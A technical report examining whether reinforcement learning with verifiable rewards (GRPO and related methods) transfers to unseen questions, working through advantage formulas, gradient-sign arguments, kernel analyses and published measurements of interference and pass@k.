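# Does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards generalise to unseen questions of the same kind? Theory and evidence

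## What the training does and what counts as an unseen question

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each question, the program marks each one correct or incorrect, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the correct ones more likely. Developers apply RLVR mainly to mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, usually with a model that has already learned to write fluent text from a large collection of documents. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, but researchers had already trained models on mathematics in much the same way.

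Nobody needs a model to answer the training questions, because whoever assembled them can already tell a right answer from a wrong one. The training is useful only if the model also gets better at questions outside the training set. Whether it does depends a good deal on how much those questions differ from the training questions, so judging the evidence requires a definition of "unseen".

### From a check to an update

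In the 24 game, each question gives four numbers, and the player must make 24 from them with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets, using every number exactly once. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, a solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists this game among the puzzles in the training data of R1, the model that brought RLVR to wide attention.

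During training the model receives the question as text and produces, say, eight responses, which differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. A response is everything the model writes, including false starts and the final expression. A short program evaluates each final expression and checks whether it uses the right numbers. A response that passes gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, regardless of the reasoning that led to the final expression.

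For most mathematics questions the program simply compares the final answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek's team collected 26,000 such questions and left out proofs, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. The restriction bites harder than one might expect: Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, looked at real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematical ones had a single-term numerical answer that simple rules could verify. (Checks also make mistakes, which can distort both the training and the test scores.)

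The older alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate full written solutions. DeepSeek-AI argues that such solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a solver needs. RLVR requires no written solutions, but the model has to find a correct response by trial and error.

An algorithm has to turn the ones and zeros into changes to the model. *Tulu 3* used an established method, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common choice, does without the second network and compares each response with the others in its group. It gives every response a weight called the advantage: the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Write r for the reward and p for the share of correct responses. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the average is p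 and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so

advantage = (r − p) / √(p(1−p)).

Suppose 2 of the 8 responses to the 24-game question are correct. Then p = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two positive weights and the six negative ones cancel exactly. (Some code divides by the sample standard deviation, the version in *SPPO* (2026), which gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the same group. Only the scale differs.)

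GRPO then makes responses with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, in proportion to their weights. A cap limits how much an update can improve the training objective by changing a response's probability, and many versions add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the one training started from. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows algebraically that the procedure amounts to widening the margin between correct and incorrect responses within each group. Every word of a response carries the same weight, so if a response reaches the right answer through a faulty step, GRPO reinforces that step as much as the sound ones.

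The weights shift with the difficulty of the question:

| Correct responses out of 8 | p | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, points out that training strongly reinforces a rare success on a question the model usually fails and strongly penalises a rare failure on one it usually solves.

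In the top and bottom rows, the eight responses are either all correct or all incorrect, so each reward equals the average, and the numerator and standard deviation are both zero. Implementations avoid dividing zero by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator or, as Su and colleagues do, by setting the advantages to zero. Either way, the question contributes nothing to the update, so the algorithm treats a question the model has mastered the same as one it cannot solve.

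Groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong are common. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no success in about 43% of cases (0.9 to the eighth power). *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the average number of responses needed to get both a success and a failure on such a question at about ten. *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system, discards the uniform groups and keeps sampling questions until mixed groups fill the batch. With this step added to the system's other changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 42 to 50. The developers also found that the number of questions with every response correct keeps growing during training, so without the filter the useful part of each batch shrinks. Mixed groups differ in how much they change the model. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives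 that the size of a question's update contains the factor √(p(1−p)), where p is the model's success rate on that question. This factor peaks when the model succeeds half the time.

### Four quantities

The *success rate* of a question q, written p(q), is the probability that one sampled response to it is correct. The p in the GRPO formula is a crude estimate of p(q) from a handful of responses. With eight responses, it can only be a multiple of one eighth.

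*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For independent responses to a single question it equals 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the success rate. A success rate of 0.25 already gives a pass@8 of 90%, and at large k the measure barely distinguishes between a model that solves a question occasionally and one that solves it every time. The success rate and pass@k can move in opposite directions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on two other mathematics benchmarks. Between the fifth pass and the last, the average success rate rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became slightly more reliable but lost some problems that it could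 previously solve given enough tries. Below, "success" alone means the success rate.

*Transfer* is how much training on some questions changes a model's success on held-out questions, which are kept back for testing. It can be positive, zero or negative, and *Tulu 3* reports results close to all three. Its developers trained on about 30,000 prompts, including the training portions of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On the test portions, the model with eight billion parameters rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The MATH result is slightly inflated because the developers used that score to help choose which saved version of the model to keep. The model with 70 billion parameters stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model fell from 68.7% to 68.2%, a difference too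 small to rely on. *Tulu 3* says that a better average across all evaluations is "not guaranteed".

The *generalisation gap* is success on the training questions minus success on held-out questions from the same distribution. In the run by Chen and colleagues, both figures rose together for the first five passes. After that, success on the training questions climbed from 68.69% to 77.06% while success on held-out MATH problems stayed at around 72%, so the gap went from roughly −3 points to +5. The starting value probably reflects some difference between the two sets of problems or in how the team sampled the responses, so the change of about eight points is more informative. Because held-out success did not fall, the widening gap means that further training stopped improving results beyond the training set, which is a much weaker finding than negative transfer. A gap near zero doesn't prove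 that training worked, since a model that learned nothing would also have one.

### Why transfer is not automatic

The expression (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 is correct for 4, 7, 8 and 8 but wrong for almost any other four numbers. Each response is checked only against its own question, and its advantage is calculated from the average and standard deviation of the rewards in a single group of responses to that question. A model that memorised one working expression per training question would therefore get exactly the same rewards as a model that had learned how to search for expressions.

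Ordinary classification is easier in this respect because every example shares the same set of labels. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can give a new picture the same label as similar ones. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that each question in RLVR instead has an "instance-specific solution space". They wanted to use questions with known answers to guide training on questions without them, and found that simply mixing the two kinds improved accuracy by only 0.6% over training on the answered questions alone.

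Mroueh's proof that GRPO training raises success rates does not cover unseen questions. It shows that, under mild assumptions, repeated updates bring a question's success rate to a level above where it started, provided it did not start at zero. The proof assumes that the model can adjust its responses to each question independently of the others. The equation for a question's success rate contains only that question's own past and starting success rates and some constants of the algorithm. Under this idealised assumption, there is no reason to expect training on one question to improve success on another.

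Transfer is possible in real models because they lack that independence. One set of parameters produces the responses to every question, so an update made for one puzzle also changes the responses to others. Whether it helps or harms another puzzle depends on whether the gradients of the two puzzles' success rates point in similar or opposing directions. An update that makes the model more likely to split 24 into 4 × 6 and try to build each factor helps many puzzles, while one that only strengthens the link between "4, 7, 8, 8" and a particular string of symbols helps no other puzzle.

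### Four grades of "unseen"

The unseen questions most like the training questions are *new instances from the same generator*. The program that produced the training questions draws a new set of four numbers, such as 1, 5, 5 and 5, and nothing else changes. The only way to make 24 from these numbers uses a fraction, 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5). A model that had learned to combine only whole numbers, which is enough for 4, 7, 8 and 8, would fail. Because questions from one generator can require different methods, new instances do test generalisation, and a model may solve only some of them.

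The next kind of unseen question uses a *new rule or function in the same format*. The question again shows 1, 5, 5 and 5 and asks for 24, but it forbids division and allows raising one number to the power of another. The fraction trick now gets no reward, while 5 × 5 − 1⁵ is correct. Relying on a memorised answer, or on a fixed recipe that ignores the wording of the question, hurts the model here. General skill at searching through expressions and doing the arithmetic should still help.

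The question is mainly about these two grades, new instances and new rules. Both stay within what can reasonably be called a task family, a set of questions that share a generating procedure or a solution method but differ in their particulars. If RLVR failed on new instances, it would be using a lot of compute to store answers. If it succeeded on new instances but failed on new rules, it would be teaching procedures that stop working when the rules change slightly.

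A *longer or harder instance* keeps the same rules but takes more work to solve. For example, the model might be given six numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 11, instead of four. One solution is then 3 × 8 × (11 − 7 − 5 + 2). Counting every order, bracketing and choice of operation, four numbers allow 7,680 expressions and six allow about 31 million. Researchers dispute how far RLVR carries over to such questions, and the dispute is hard to settle partly because failures are hard to interpret. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time completes a three-step calculation without error 86% of the time, but the same method completes a five-step one only 77% of the time. Even a model that has learned the general method should therefore succeed less often on longer questions, and only a drop much larger than expected suggests that it has not learned the method.

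The last grade is a *different kind of task*, such as a Zebra puzzle, in which the solver reads clues about a row of houses and works out who owns the zebra. Unlike the 24 game, it involves no arithmetic and no expression to build. Practice at the 24 game might help through general habits, such as checking a result before giving it, but there is little reason to expect this. Tasks of a different kind fall outside this report's question, so a model can fail at them and still generalise very well within the family.

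A question's grade depends on the model's training set, so the same question can have different grades for different models. The R1 training data contained Zebra puzzles, ciphers and the 24 game, so a fresh Zebra puzzle is only a new instance for that model. Published labels are looser than these four grades. Yang and colleagues treat six mathematics benchmarks as in-domain and three tests of science and general knowledge as out-of-distribution, and their in-domain group includes both MATH-500, a sample of MATH problems, and the far harder AIME. An experimenter who uses a puzzle generator can state exactly what changed between training and test. Collections of competition problems have no generator, so deciding whether a held-out problem is a new instance or needs a new method often takes judgement.

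## When a training step on one question helps another: the argument from gradient signs

In a real model, all questions share one set of parameters, often several billion numbers. The *gradient* of a success rate p(q) lists, for each parameter, the rate at which p(q) changes as that parameter grows. A small move of the parameters in the direction of the gradient raises p(q) faster than any other move of the same length. The same move also changes p(q′) for another question q′, which may not be in the training set, and a short calculation shows whether p(q′) rises or falls.

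### The gradient of a success rate

Let π(y|q) be the probability that the model answers question q with response y. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇log π(y|q), is the direction that makes y more likely. The success rate p(q) is the sum of π(y|q) over all correct responses. Since the gradient of π is π times the gradient of log π,

∇p = p g⁺,

where g⁺ is the average of ∇log π over the correct responses, each counted in proportion to its probability. Let g⁻ be the same average over the incorrect responses. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever values the parameters take, so the gradient of the total must be zero:

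p g⁺ + (1−p) g⁻ = 0.

It follows that g⁺ and g⁻ point in exactly opposite directions, and that ∇p also equals −(1−p) g⁻. Making the correct responses more likely on average and making the incorrect ones less likely on average are the same move. Solving for g⁺ and g⁻ and subtracting gives

∇p = p(1−p)(g⁺ − g⁻).

*On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) proves this identity and calls the difference g⁺ − g⁻ the "Gradient Gap". The gap gives the direction of improvement without the factor p(1−p), which shrinks towards zero when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

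GRPO follows the same direction. Its advantage formula gives each correct response the weight √((1−p)/p) and each incorrect one the weight −√(p/(1−p)), and a response pushes the parameters along its own ∇log π, multiplied by its weight. In a very large group a share p of the responses is correct, so the average push is

p · √((1−p)/p) · g⁺ − (1−p) · √(p/(1−p)) · g⁻ = √(p(1−p)) (g⁺ − g⁻) = ∇p / √(p(1−p)).

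The expected step is therefore the gradient of the success rate p multiplied by a positive factor. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives the same result from the quantity GRPO maximises, which is close to arcsin(√p). The derivative of arcsin(√p) is 1/(2√(p(1−p))), which matches that factor up to a constant.

This calculation ignores the cap on updates, any penalty for moving away from the reference model, and differences in response length. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution to the step by its number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so when responses differ in length, the step no longer points exactly along ∇p.

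### The sign rule

Let η be the step size. One expected step on q moves the parameters by η∇p(q)/√(p(q)(1−p(q))). To first order, meaning for a small enough step, the change in another question's success rate is the inner product of that question's gradient with the move:

Δp(q′) ≈ η · [∇p(q) · ∇p(q′)] / √(p(q)(1−p(q))).

The inner product is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. It is positive when the lists point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles. The step size and the square root are both positive, so the sign of the inner product, which is called the influence between the two questions, alone determines whether training on q helps or harms q′.

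The rule is symmetric. If a step on an easy puzzle helps a hard one, then a step on the hard one, taken from the same parameters, helps the easy one. The sizes of the two effects can differ, because the square root in the formula is computed for the question being trained on. A hard question with no success in its group produces no step.

Success rates near zero move slowly even when the gradients agree. The gradient ∇p(q′) contains the factor p(q′)(1−p(q′)), which is 0.24 for a success rate of 0.4 but about 0.001 for a success rate of 0.001. The *log-odds*, log(p/(1−p)), is a better measure in such cases. It changes by η√(p(q)(1−p(q))) times the inner product of the two Gradient Gaps. If the model hardly ever solves a question, the log-odds can therefore rise steadily for a long time before the success rate visibly changes.

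In practice, each update averages the steps for a batch of questions. To first order, their effects on q′ add up, each with its own sign and size. If q′ is in the batch, one term in the sum comes from its own step and can't be negative, because the inner product of a gradient with itself is a sum of squares. A held-out question has no such term, so its success rate changes only through the other questions' steps, and nothing in the algorithm guarantees that their combined effect is positive.

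### Three questions and three parameters

A model with three parameters is enough to show both outcomes. Suppose the success rate of a question is p = σ(w·φ), where w holds the three parameters, φ is a list of three numbers describing the question, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The gradient is then p(1−p)φ. Take

- φ(q) = (1, 1, 0), with p(q) = 0.25
- φ(q′) = (1, 0, 1), with p(q′) = 0.4
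- φ(q″) = (−1, 0, 1), with p(q″) = 0.4.

The parameters w = (0, −1.10, −0.41) produce these starting rates. In the 24 game, the first parameter could represent a preference for staying with whole numbers. That preference helps with 4, 7, 8 and 8, which can represent q. It hurts with 1, 5, 5 and 5, which can represent q″, because their only solution uses a fraction. The second parameter is a trick that only q needs, and the third is a skill that both q′ and q″ need.

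With a step size of 0.1, an expected GRPO step on q moves the parameters by 0.1 × √(0.25 × 0.75) × φ(q), which is about (0.043, 0.043, 0). For q′ the quantity w·φ rises by 0.043, and multiplying by 0.4 × 0.6 gives a rise in success of about 0.010. For q″ the quantity falls by 0.043, and success falls by 0.010. Recomputing the probabilities exactly gives 0.4104 and 0.3897, so the first-order estimate is good here. Repeating the exercise with a step on q″ fills in the second row:

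| Trained on | Change in p(q) | Change in p(q′) | Change in p(q″) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | +0.0162 | +0.0104 | −0.0104 |
| q″ | −0.0092 | 0 | +0.0235 |

A training step on either q or q″ lowers the success rate on the other, as the symmetry of the rule requires. Taking both steps together still raises all three success rates, by about 0.007, 0.010 and 0.013. For q and q″, the gain from each question's own step outweighs the loss from the other's. If q″ had been held out, training on q alone would have made the model worse at q″, although both questions come from the same puzzle generator.

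### From questions to responses: the neural tangent kernel

The influence between two questions is built from many smaller influences between single responses. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give the formula. When the model trains on response y to question q, the log-probability of response y′ to question q′ changes by

Δlog π(y′|q′) = η · K · A, plus an error of order η²,

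where A is the advantage of y, and K is the inner product of ∇log π(y|q) and ∇log π(y′|q′). Researchers call K the *neural tangent kernel*. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two things are, and this one scores similarity by the model's own parameters: K is large when the changes that make one response likelier also make the other likelier. The name comes from the theory of infinitely wide neural networks, in which the kernel stays fixed throughout training. In a real model it changes along with the parameters.

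A correct response, with its positive advantage, raises every response that the kernel scores as similar to it. An incorrect one lowers everything similar to it. Averaging K over pairs of responses recovers the sign rule, because ∇p = p g⁺ for both questions. Writing p and p′ for the two success rates and I for ∇p(q)·∇p(q′), the averages are:

- correct with correct: I / (p p′)
- incorrect with incorrect: I / ((1−p)(1−p′))
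- correct response to q with incorrect response to q′: −I / (p(1−p′))
- incorrect response to q with correct response to q′: −I / ((1−p)p′).

In the three-parameter example, I = 0.045 for q and q′, and the four averages are 0.45, 0.10, −0.30 and −0.15. These averages cannot vary independently, so if correct responses to the two questions resemble each other on average, incorrect responses do too, and correct responses to one question oppose incorrect responses to the other.

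Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, write the total effect on a response y′ as an average over training questions, a form they take from earlier work. Each question contributes the covariance between its reward and the kernel, which is positive when the responses that resemble y′ tend to be the rewarded ones. For intuition, suppose the kernel has a positive value κ for responses that share some habit with y′ and is zero for all others. The contribution of a question is then

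κ × (share of responses with the habit) × (success rate among those responses − overall success rate).

Suppose 30% of the responses to a 24-game question try to split the target into 4 × 6, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 25% of all responses. The contribution is κ × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045κ, so training on this question strengthens the habit on every question. If only 10% of the attempts had succeeded, the contribution would have been −0.045κ. A habit spreads when, across the questions where the model uses it, it succeeds more often than the average response. An expression that works for only one question gets no such support from the others, and if the model tries it on them, training makes it less likely.

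Li and colleagues tested the role of parameter sharing with a very small network trained on 64 multiplication questions such as 6 × 7. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. They made the checker accept one wrong answer per question and varied how many questions accepted the same one. In the shared network, each doubling of that number raised the wrong answers' share of the rewarded probability by 0.021. When each question had its own copy of the network, starting from identical parameters, the increase was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment was tiny and the answers contained no reasoning, but the two conditions differed only in whether the questions shared parameters.

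In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the same first-order expansion but argue that the terms between different questions are negligible unless the questions and the reasoning are very similar. A language model's gradients have billions of entries, and two random directions in a space that large are almost exactly at right angles. With 1.5 billion entries, the cosine between them is typically about 0.00003.

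Gradients aren't random directions, though. Two solutions in English that both end by checking a sum use much of the same computation in the model. Zhou and colleagues' supporting lemma doesn't settle the point, because it assumes the disputed claim that the gradients of the scores behind different responses are at right angles. There are also so many cross terms that they can matter in total even if each is small. The argument does give a reason to expect one question's influence on another to fade quickly as the questions become less alike.

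What kind of similarity the kernel picks up is another matter. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits it into two parts. At each position in a text, the model condenses everything so far into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ, and a final layer W turns φ into a score for every possible next token. For two positions with features φ and φ′, the kernel is

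(φ · φ′) × identity matrix + W (∂φ/∂θ)(∂φ′/∂θ)ᵀ Wᵀ.

The left-hand term, the *representation part*, comes from changing the final layer and depends only on how similar the two feature vectors are. The right-hand term, the *gradient part*, comes from changing everything below the final layer and compares how the two feature vectors respond to changes in the parameters.

The representation part is crude. Tomihari measured the cosine between feature vectors from different texts, which averaged 0.61 in a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.66 in another with 3 billion. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so every inner product in both samples was positive. Tomihari then proves that when the inner products are non-negative, rewarding a sampled token raises that token's score at another position more than any other token's, whatever the context there. If a rewarded solution to one puzzle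 contains an 8, this part of the kernel also pushes up the score of an 8 most in the middle of a different puzzle, where an 8 may be useless.

Some of these pushes cancel in GRPO, since correct and incorrect responses share many tokens and their weights have opposite signs. Still, a method that carries over from one set of numbers to another must produce different tokens in different contexts. In this analysis, only the gradient part can link two cases that need different tokens.

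### A stronger claim about task families

The sign rule describes what happens if the inner product is positive. In an appendix to *TRAPO*, Yang and colleagues try to prove a stronger result for any two questions q and q′ from the same task family with similar structure and difficulty. They claim in Proposition A.6 that a GRPO update on q makes every correct response to q′ more likely and every incorrect one less likely. They use this result to motivate comparing how success rates on different questions change during training.

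The proof considers an infinitely wide network and rests on three assumptions about the kernel:

- Correct–correct alignment: K is positive for every correct response to q paired with every correct response to q′.
- Incorrect–incorrect alignment: K is positive for every incorrect response to q paired with every incorrect response to q′.
- Correct–incorrect orthogonality: K is zero for every correct response to one question paired with an incorrect response to the other.

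The change in the log-probability of y′ is a positive weight times the sum of its kernels with the correct responses to q, minus a positive weight times the sum of its kernels with the incorrect ones. If y′ is correct, alignment makes the first sum positive and orthogonality makes the second zero, so y′ becomes more likely. If y′ is incorrect, the first sum is zero and the second is positive, so y′ becomes less likely.

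The assumptions contradict one another, however. The following check is this report's own calculation, not a published result. Take any correct response y′ to q′, and form the inner product of its gradient with the identity p g⁺ + (1−p) g⁻ = 0 for question q. This gives

p × (average K between y′ and the correct responses to q) + (1−p) × (average K between y′ and the incorrect responses to q) = 0.

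Correct–correct alignment makes the first term positive whenever p is above zero, and orthogonality makes the second term zero. Their sum is then positive, but by the identity it must be zero. The two assumptions therefore cannot both hold for any question with p strictly between 0 and 1, and GRPO learns only from such questions. The same argument with an incorrect y′ shows that incorrect–incorrect alignment and orthogonality cannot both hold either. This is also true at infinite width, since the identity holds at every width.

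Reading "orthogonal" as "nearly orthogonal" only partly helps. Under the equation, the average kernel between y′ and the incorrect responses must equal −p/(1−p) times its average with the correct ones. That factor is −1/3 at p = 0.25. At p = 0.5, where GRPO's updates are largest, it is −1, so the opposition is as strong as the alignment. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption by describing correct and incorrect responses as conflicting patterns, but conflict would suggest opposing gradients, which the equation requires.

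The proof also contains a sign error. It gives the update as −η times the direction that favours correct responses, as if GRPO were minimising its objective, and then absorbs the −η into the expression on the grounds that only the sign matters. But a negative factor reverses the sign, so the update as written would make correct responses less likely. GRPO maximises this objective, so the factor should be +η. With that correction, the update favours correct responses, as intended.

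Orthogonality is also unnecessary. In an expected step, the entire push on y′ equals √(p/(1−p)) times the average kernel between y′ and the correct responses to q, by the identity. Correct–correct alignment is therefore enough to make every correct response to q′ more likely. Similarly, incorrect–incorrect alignment is enough to make every incorrect response to q′ less likely. The two assumptions can hold together, as they do for q and q′ in the three-parameter example.

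The conclusion therefore holds only under an assumption about every pair of responses, and that assumption is hard to believe. For example, a response to 1, 5, 5 and 5 might build the right fraction and then copy a number wrongly in the last line. The checker would mark it incorrect, yet nearly all of its text would match a correct response, and training on correct responses to similar puzzles would probably make it more likely. In the multiplication network of Li and colleagues, the kernel was negative in 13% of cases even between identical wrong answers to different questions, and the gradients of correct answers to different questions had an average cosine of just +0.03. These figures are weak evidence about large models, because the network is far from infinitely wide and writes no reasoning that two answers could share, but they do show that alignment needs to be measured rather than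 assumed.

Without such assumptions, the argument supports only a claim about averages. If ∇p(q)·∇p(q′) is positive, a small enough expected step on q raises the success rate of q′, even if some correct responses to q′ become less likely and some incorrect ones more likely. The inner product is plausibly positive for questions in the same family, because similar questions tend to call for similar steps, but this isn't guaranteed, as q and q″ in the three-parameter example show.

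Questions of equal difficulty do not always improve together either. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports on two problems from the AIME 2024 contest that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RLVR, the resulting model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The zero is unlikely to be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of only 5% on a problem would fail all 128 attempts about once in 700 times. The comparison covers a whole training run and includes no gradients, so it cannot show that negative influence caused the loss. It does show that the starting success rate alone is not enough to predict how training will affect a question. Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct solutions during training and also report that learning some problems made solutions to others less likely.

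### How far a single step can be trusted

The sign rule holds for small steps, and Suk and Duan work out how small. Let η now be the distance the parameters move, and let μ be the inner product of the direction of movement with the question's Gradient Gap. They prove that the log-odds of success change by μη, with an error of at most Cη². The constant C grows with the length of the log-probability gradients and with how fast they can change. A positive μ therefore guarantees improvement only if η is below μ/C.

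This applies to any direction of movement, so it also covers a held-out question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C = 2. A training question with μ = 0.4 is sure to improve for any distance below 0.2. If the same move gives a held-out question μ = 0.04, that question is sure to improve only for distances below 0.02. At a distance of 0.1, the training question is sure to improve, but the held-out one might get worse even though its inner product is positive. Suk and Duan note that one update can suit some questions and not others, and that a step that is safe for some may overshoot for the rest.

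Suk and Duan show that some limit on step size is necessary by constructing a case in which μ is positive at every step but the steps are too large, so success falls every time and tends to zero. For responses made of many tokens, the safe distance is roughly inversely proportional to typical length, which may explain why GRPO's division by length makes training more stable. The safe distance also shrinks in proportion to 1−p as the success rate p approaches 100%, whereas GRPO's steps shrink only with √(p(1−p)). At p = 0.99 those factors are 0.01 and about 0.1. Suk and Duan suggest that this mismatch is why success can stall below 100%.

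When the theory is extended to many questions, its guarantee covers only average success, so individual questions can get worse. In a simulation, a simple model was trained on a pool of 100 inputs, each made of ten random numbers, to choose the correct one of 100 options. It was evaluated on 500 random inputs, and its performance improved quickly on some and hardly at all on others. It improved faster on inputs whose accumulated alignment with the updates was close to that of the training inputs. The sign rule would predict this result, though the simulation involved no language and each input had only one correct option.

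An actual training step can also differ from the expected one. With a success rate of 0.25, a group of eight responses usually contains between one and four correct ones, so the update depends on a few solutions whose gradients can differ a lot from the average g⁺. Training on a question that helps q′ on average can therefore harm q′ in a given step if the model happened to solve that question in an unusual way.

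Most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the update separately for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Rescaling can reverse the sign of the inner product between one question's update and another's gradient. Suppose two questions have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), whose inner product is +0.5. If the optimiser shrinks only the first entry of the first question's update, to a fifth of its size, the update becomes (0.2, 1), and its inner product with the second gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Li and colleagues therefore warn that their exact formula does not hold for Adam, although questions with no parameters in common still cannot affect one another.

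A training run may take hundreds of updates, and each one changes the gradients that determine the next, so two questions can help each other early and compete later. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to step-by-step analyses in general, since later steps may cancel what one step reinforces or build it up into something much stronger. The paper's measurements suggest that the effects build up. Across 13 combinations of model, data and algorithm, most parameters followed nearly straight lines during training, and so did the log-probabilities of most tokens in a fixed set of responses. A straight line typically accounted for more than 70% of the variation. Under SFT from the same base model, it accounted for around 40% of the variation in the parameters.

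Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on noise in the reward. Each response receives a single mark, which carries little information about any one token, so rare patterns receive conflicting updates that cancel, while updates to patterns common to many successful responses add up. They support this with a theorem that the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average log-probability gradient of the responses that succeeded at the start, as long as the parameters have not moved far. If that holds, an initially positive influence has a fair chance of lasting. However, the direction can be stable without helping on a particular held-out question. The common pattern that accumulates may be a general method, but it may equally be an answer format, or a preference for whole numbers that suits most of the training puzzles.

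## Measurements of how questions influence each other during training

A direct test of the sign rule would compute the success-rate gradients of two questions in a large model and take their inner product. Each gradient has billions of entries, and estimating it takes many sampled responses, so researchers have mostly measured quantities that are easier to compute. These include how the probabilities of stored responses change, how success on individual problems changes over a run, and how similar the gradients of two texts are. All of them differ from the inner product in ways that affect what the results mean.

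### Correct solutions that lose probability

Nguyen and colleagues used GRPO to train three models (Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They stored four responses from the base model to each problem as a *probe set*, and tracked how much each update changed the log-probability of the correct ones. They call the average change *interference*. *Negative interference* means that the update made correct solutions to other problems less likely on average.

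The probe problems come from the training set, so "other" here means outside the current batch. With 64 problems per update and 500 updates, a run uses at most 32,000 problems. At any step, nearly all the probe problems are outside the batch, and many have not yet been used.

Average success on four test benchmarks rose steadily during training. Meanwhile, interference gradually fell, the stored correct solutions became less likely, and pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 updates in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The other two models behaved similarly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that learning some problems hinders others, which at first seems to conflict with the rising success rate.

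A question's success rate can rise while the average log-probability of the base model's correct responses falls, because the success rate is the total probability of all correct responses. Suppose the base model solves a problem by reasoning in words 30% of the time and by writing a program 15% of the time. After training, it solves the problem in words 60% of the time and with a program 2% of the time. Success has risen from 45% to 62%, but each program solution is now 7.5 times less likely. Two thirds of the base model's correct solutions were in words and one third were programs, so their average log-probability changes by ⅔ log(0.60/0.30) + ⅓ log(0.02/0.15) ≈ −0.21.

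For correct responses sampled from the base model, the general formula is

average change in log-probability = log(p_new / p_base) − D.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mix of correct responses has moved from the base model's mix. It is never negative. In the example the first term is 0.32 and D is 0.53. Even a doubling of the success rate adds only 0.69, while D accumulates over the hundreds of tokens in a response, so small changes of wording can easily outweigh it. Almost any run that changes how the model writes will therefore produce negative values. (Nguyen and colleagues sampled the probe set at a slightly reduced temperature, which makes the formula approximate for their data.)

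D is zero at the start of training and grows only with the square of the distance the parameters move. Interference during the first few updates therefore equals the change in the log of the success rate, so these updates test the sign rule. Later values also reflect some correct solutions replacing others, so the downward drift doesn't show that success on other problems fell. On the test benchmarks, success ended higher in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, though for Llama on AIME 2025 it rose only from 0.32% to 0.38%.

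The lost solutions still matter when a model gets many attempts. At the largest k tested, pass@k fell in ten of the twelve combinations. Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and found that pass@128 fell most in pairs where the earlier checkpoint's correct solutions had lost the most probability.

Part of the loss occurred because the Qwen models had almost stopped writing programs to solve problems by the end of training. At the start, they solved some problems with programs and others in words. Words worked better on the training problems, but programs had worked better on Minerva, one of the test benchmarks. A method that succeeds more often than average on the training questions can thus spread to questions where it is the worse choice. Even so, the smaller Qwen model's success rate on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, while its pass@256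 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. GRPO's cap on updates did little to prevent such side effects because it applies only to responses in the batch. The share of probability changes beyond the cap stayed stable for those responses but grew on the probe set.

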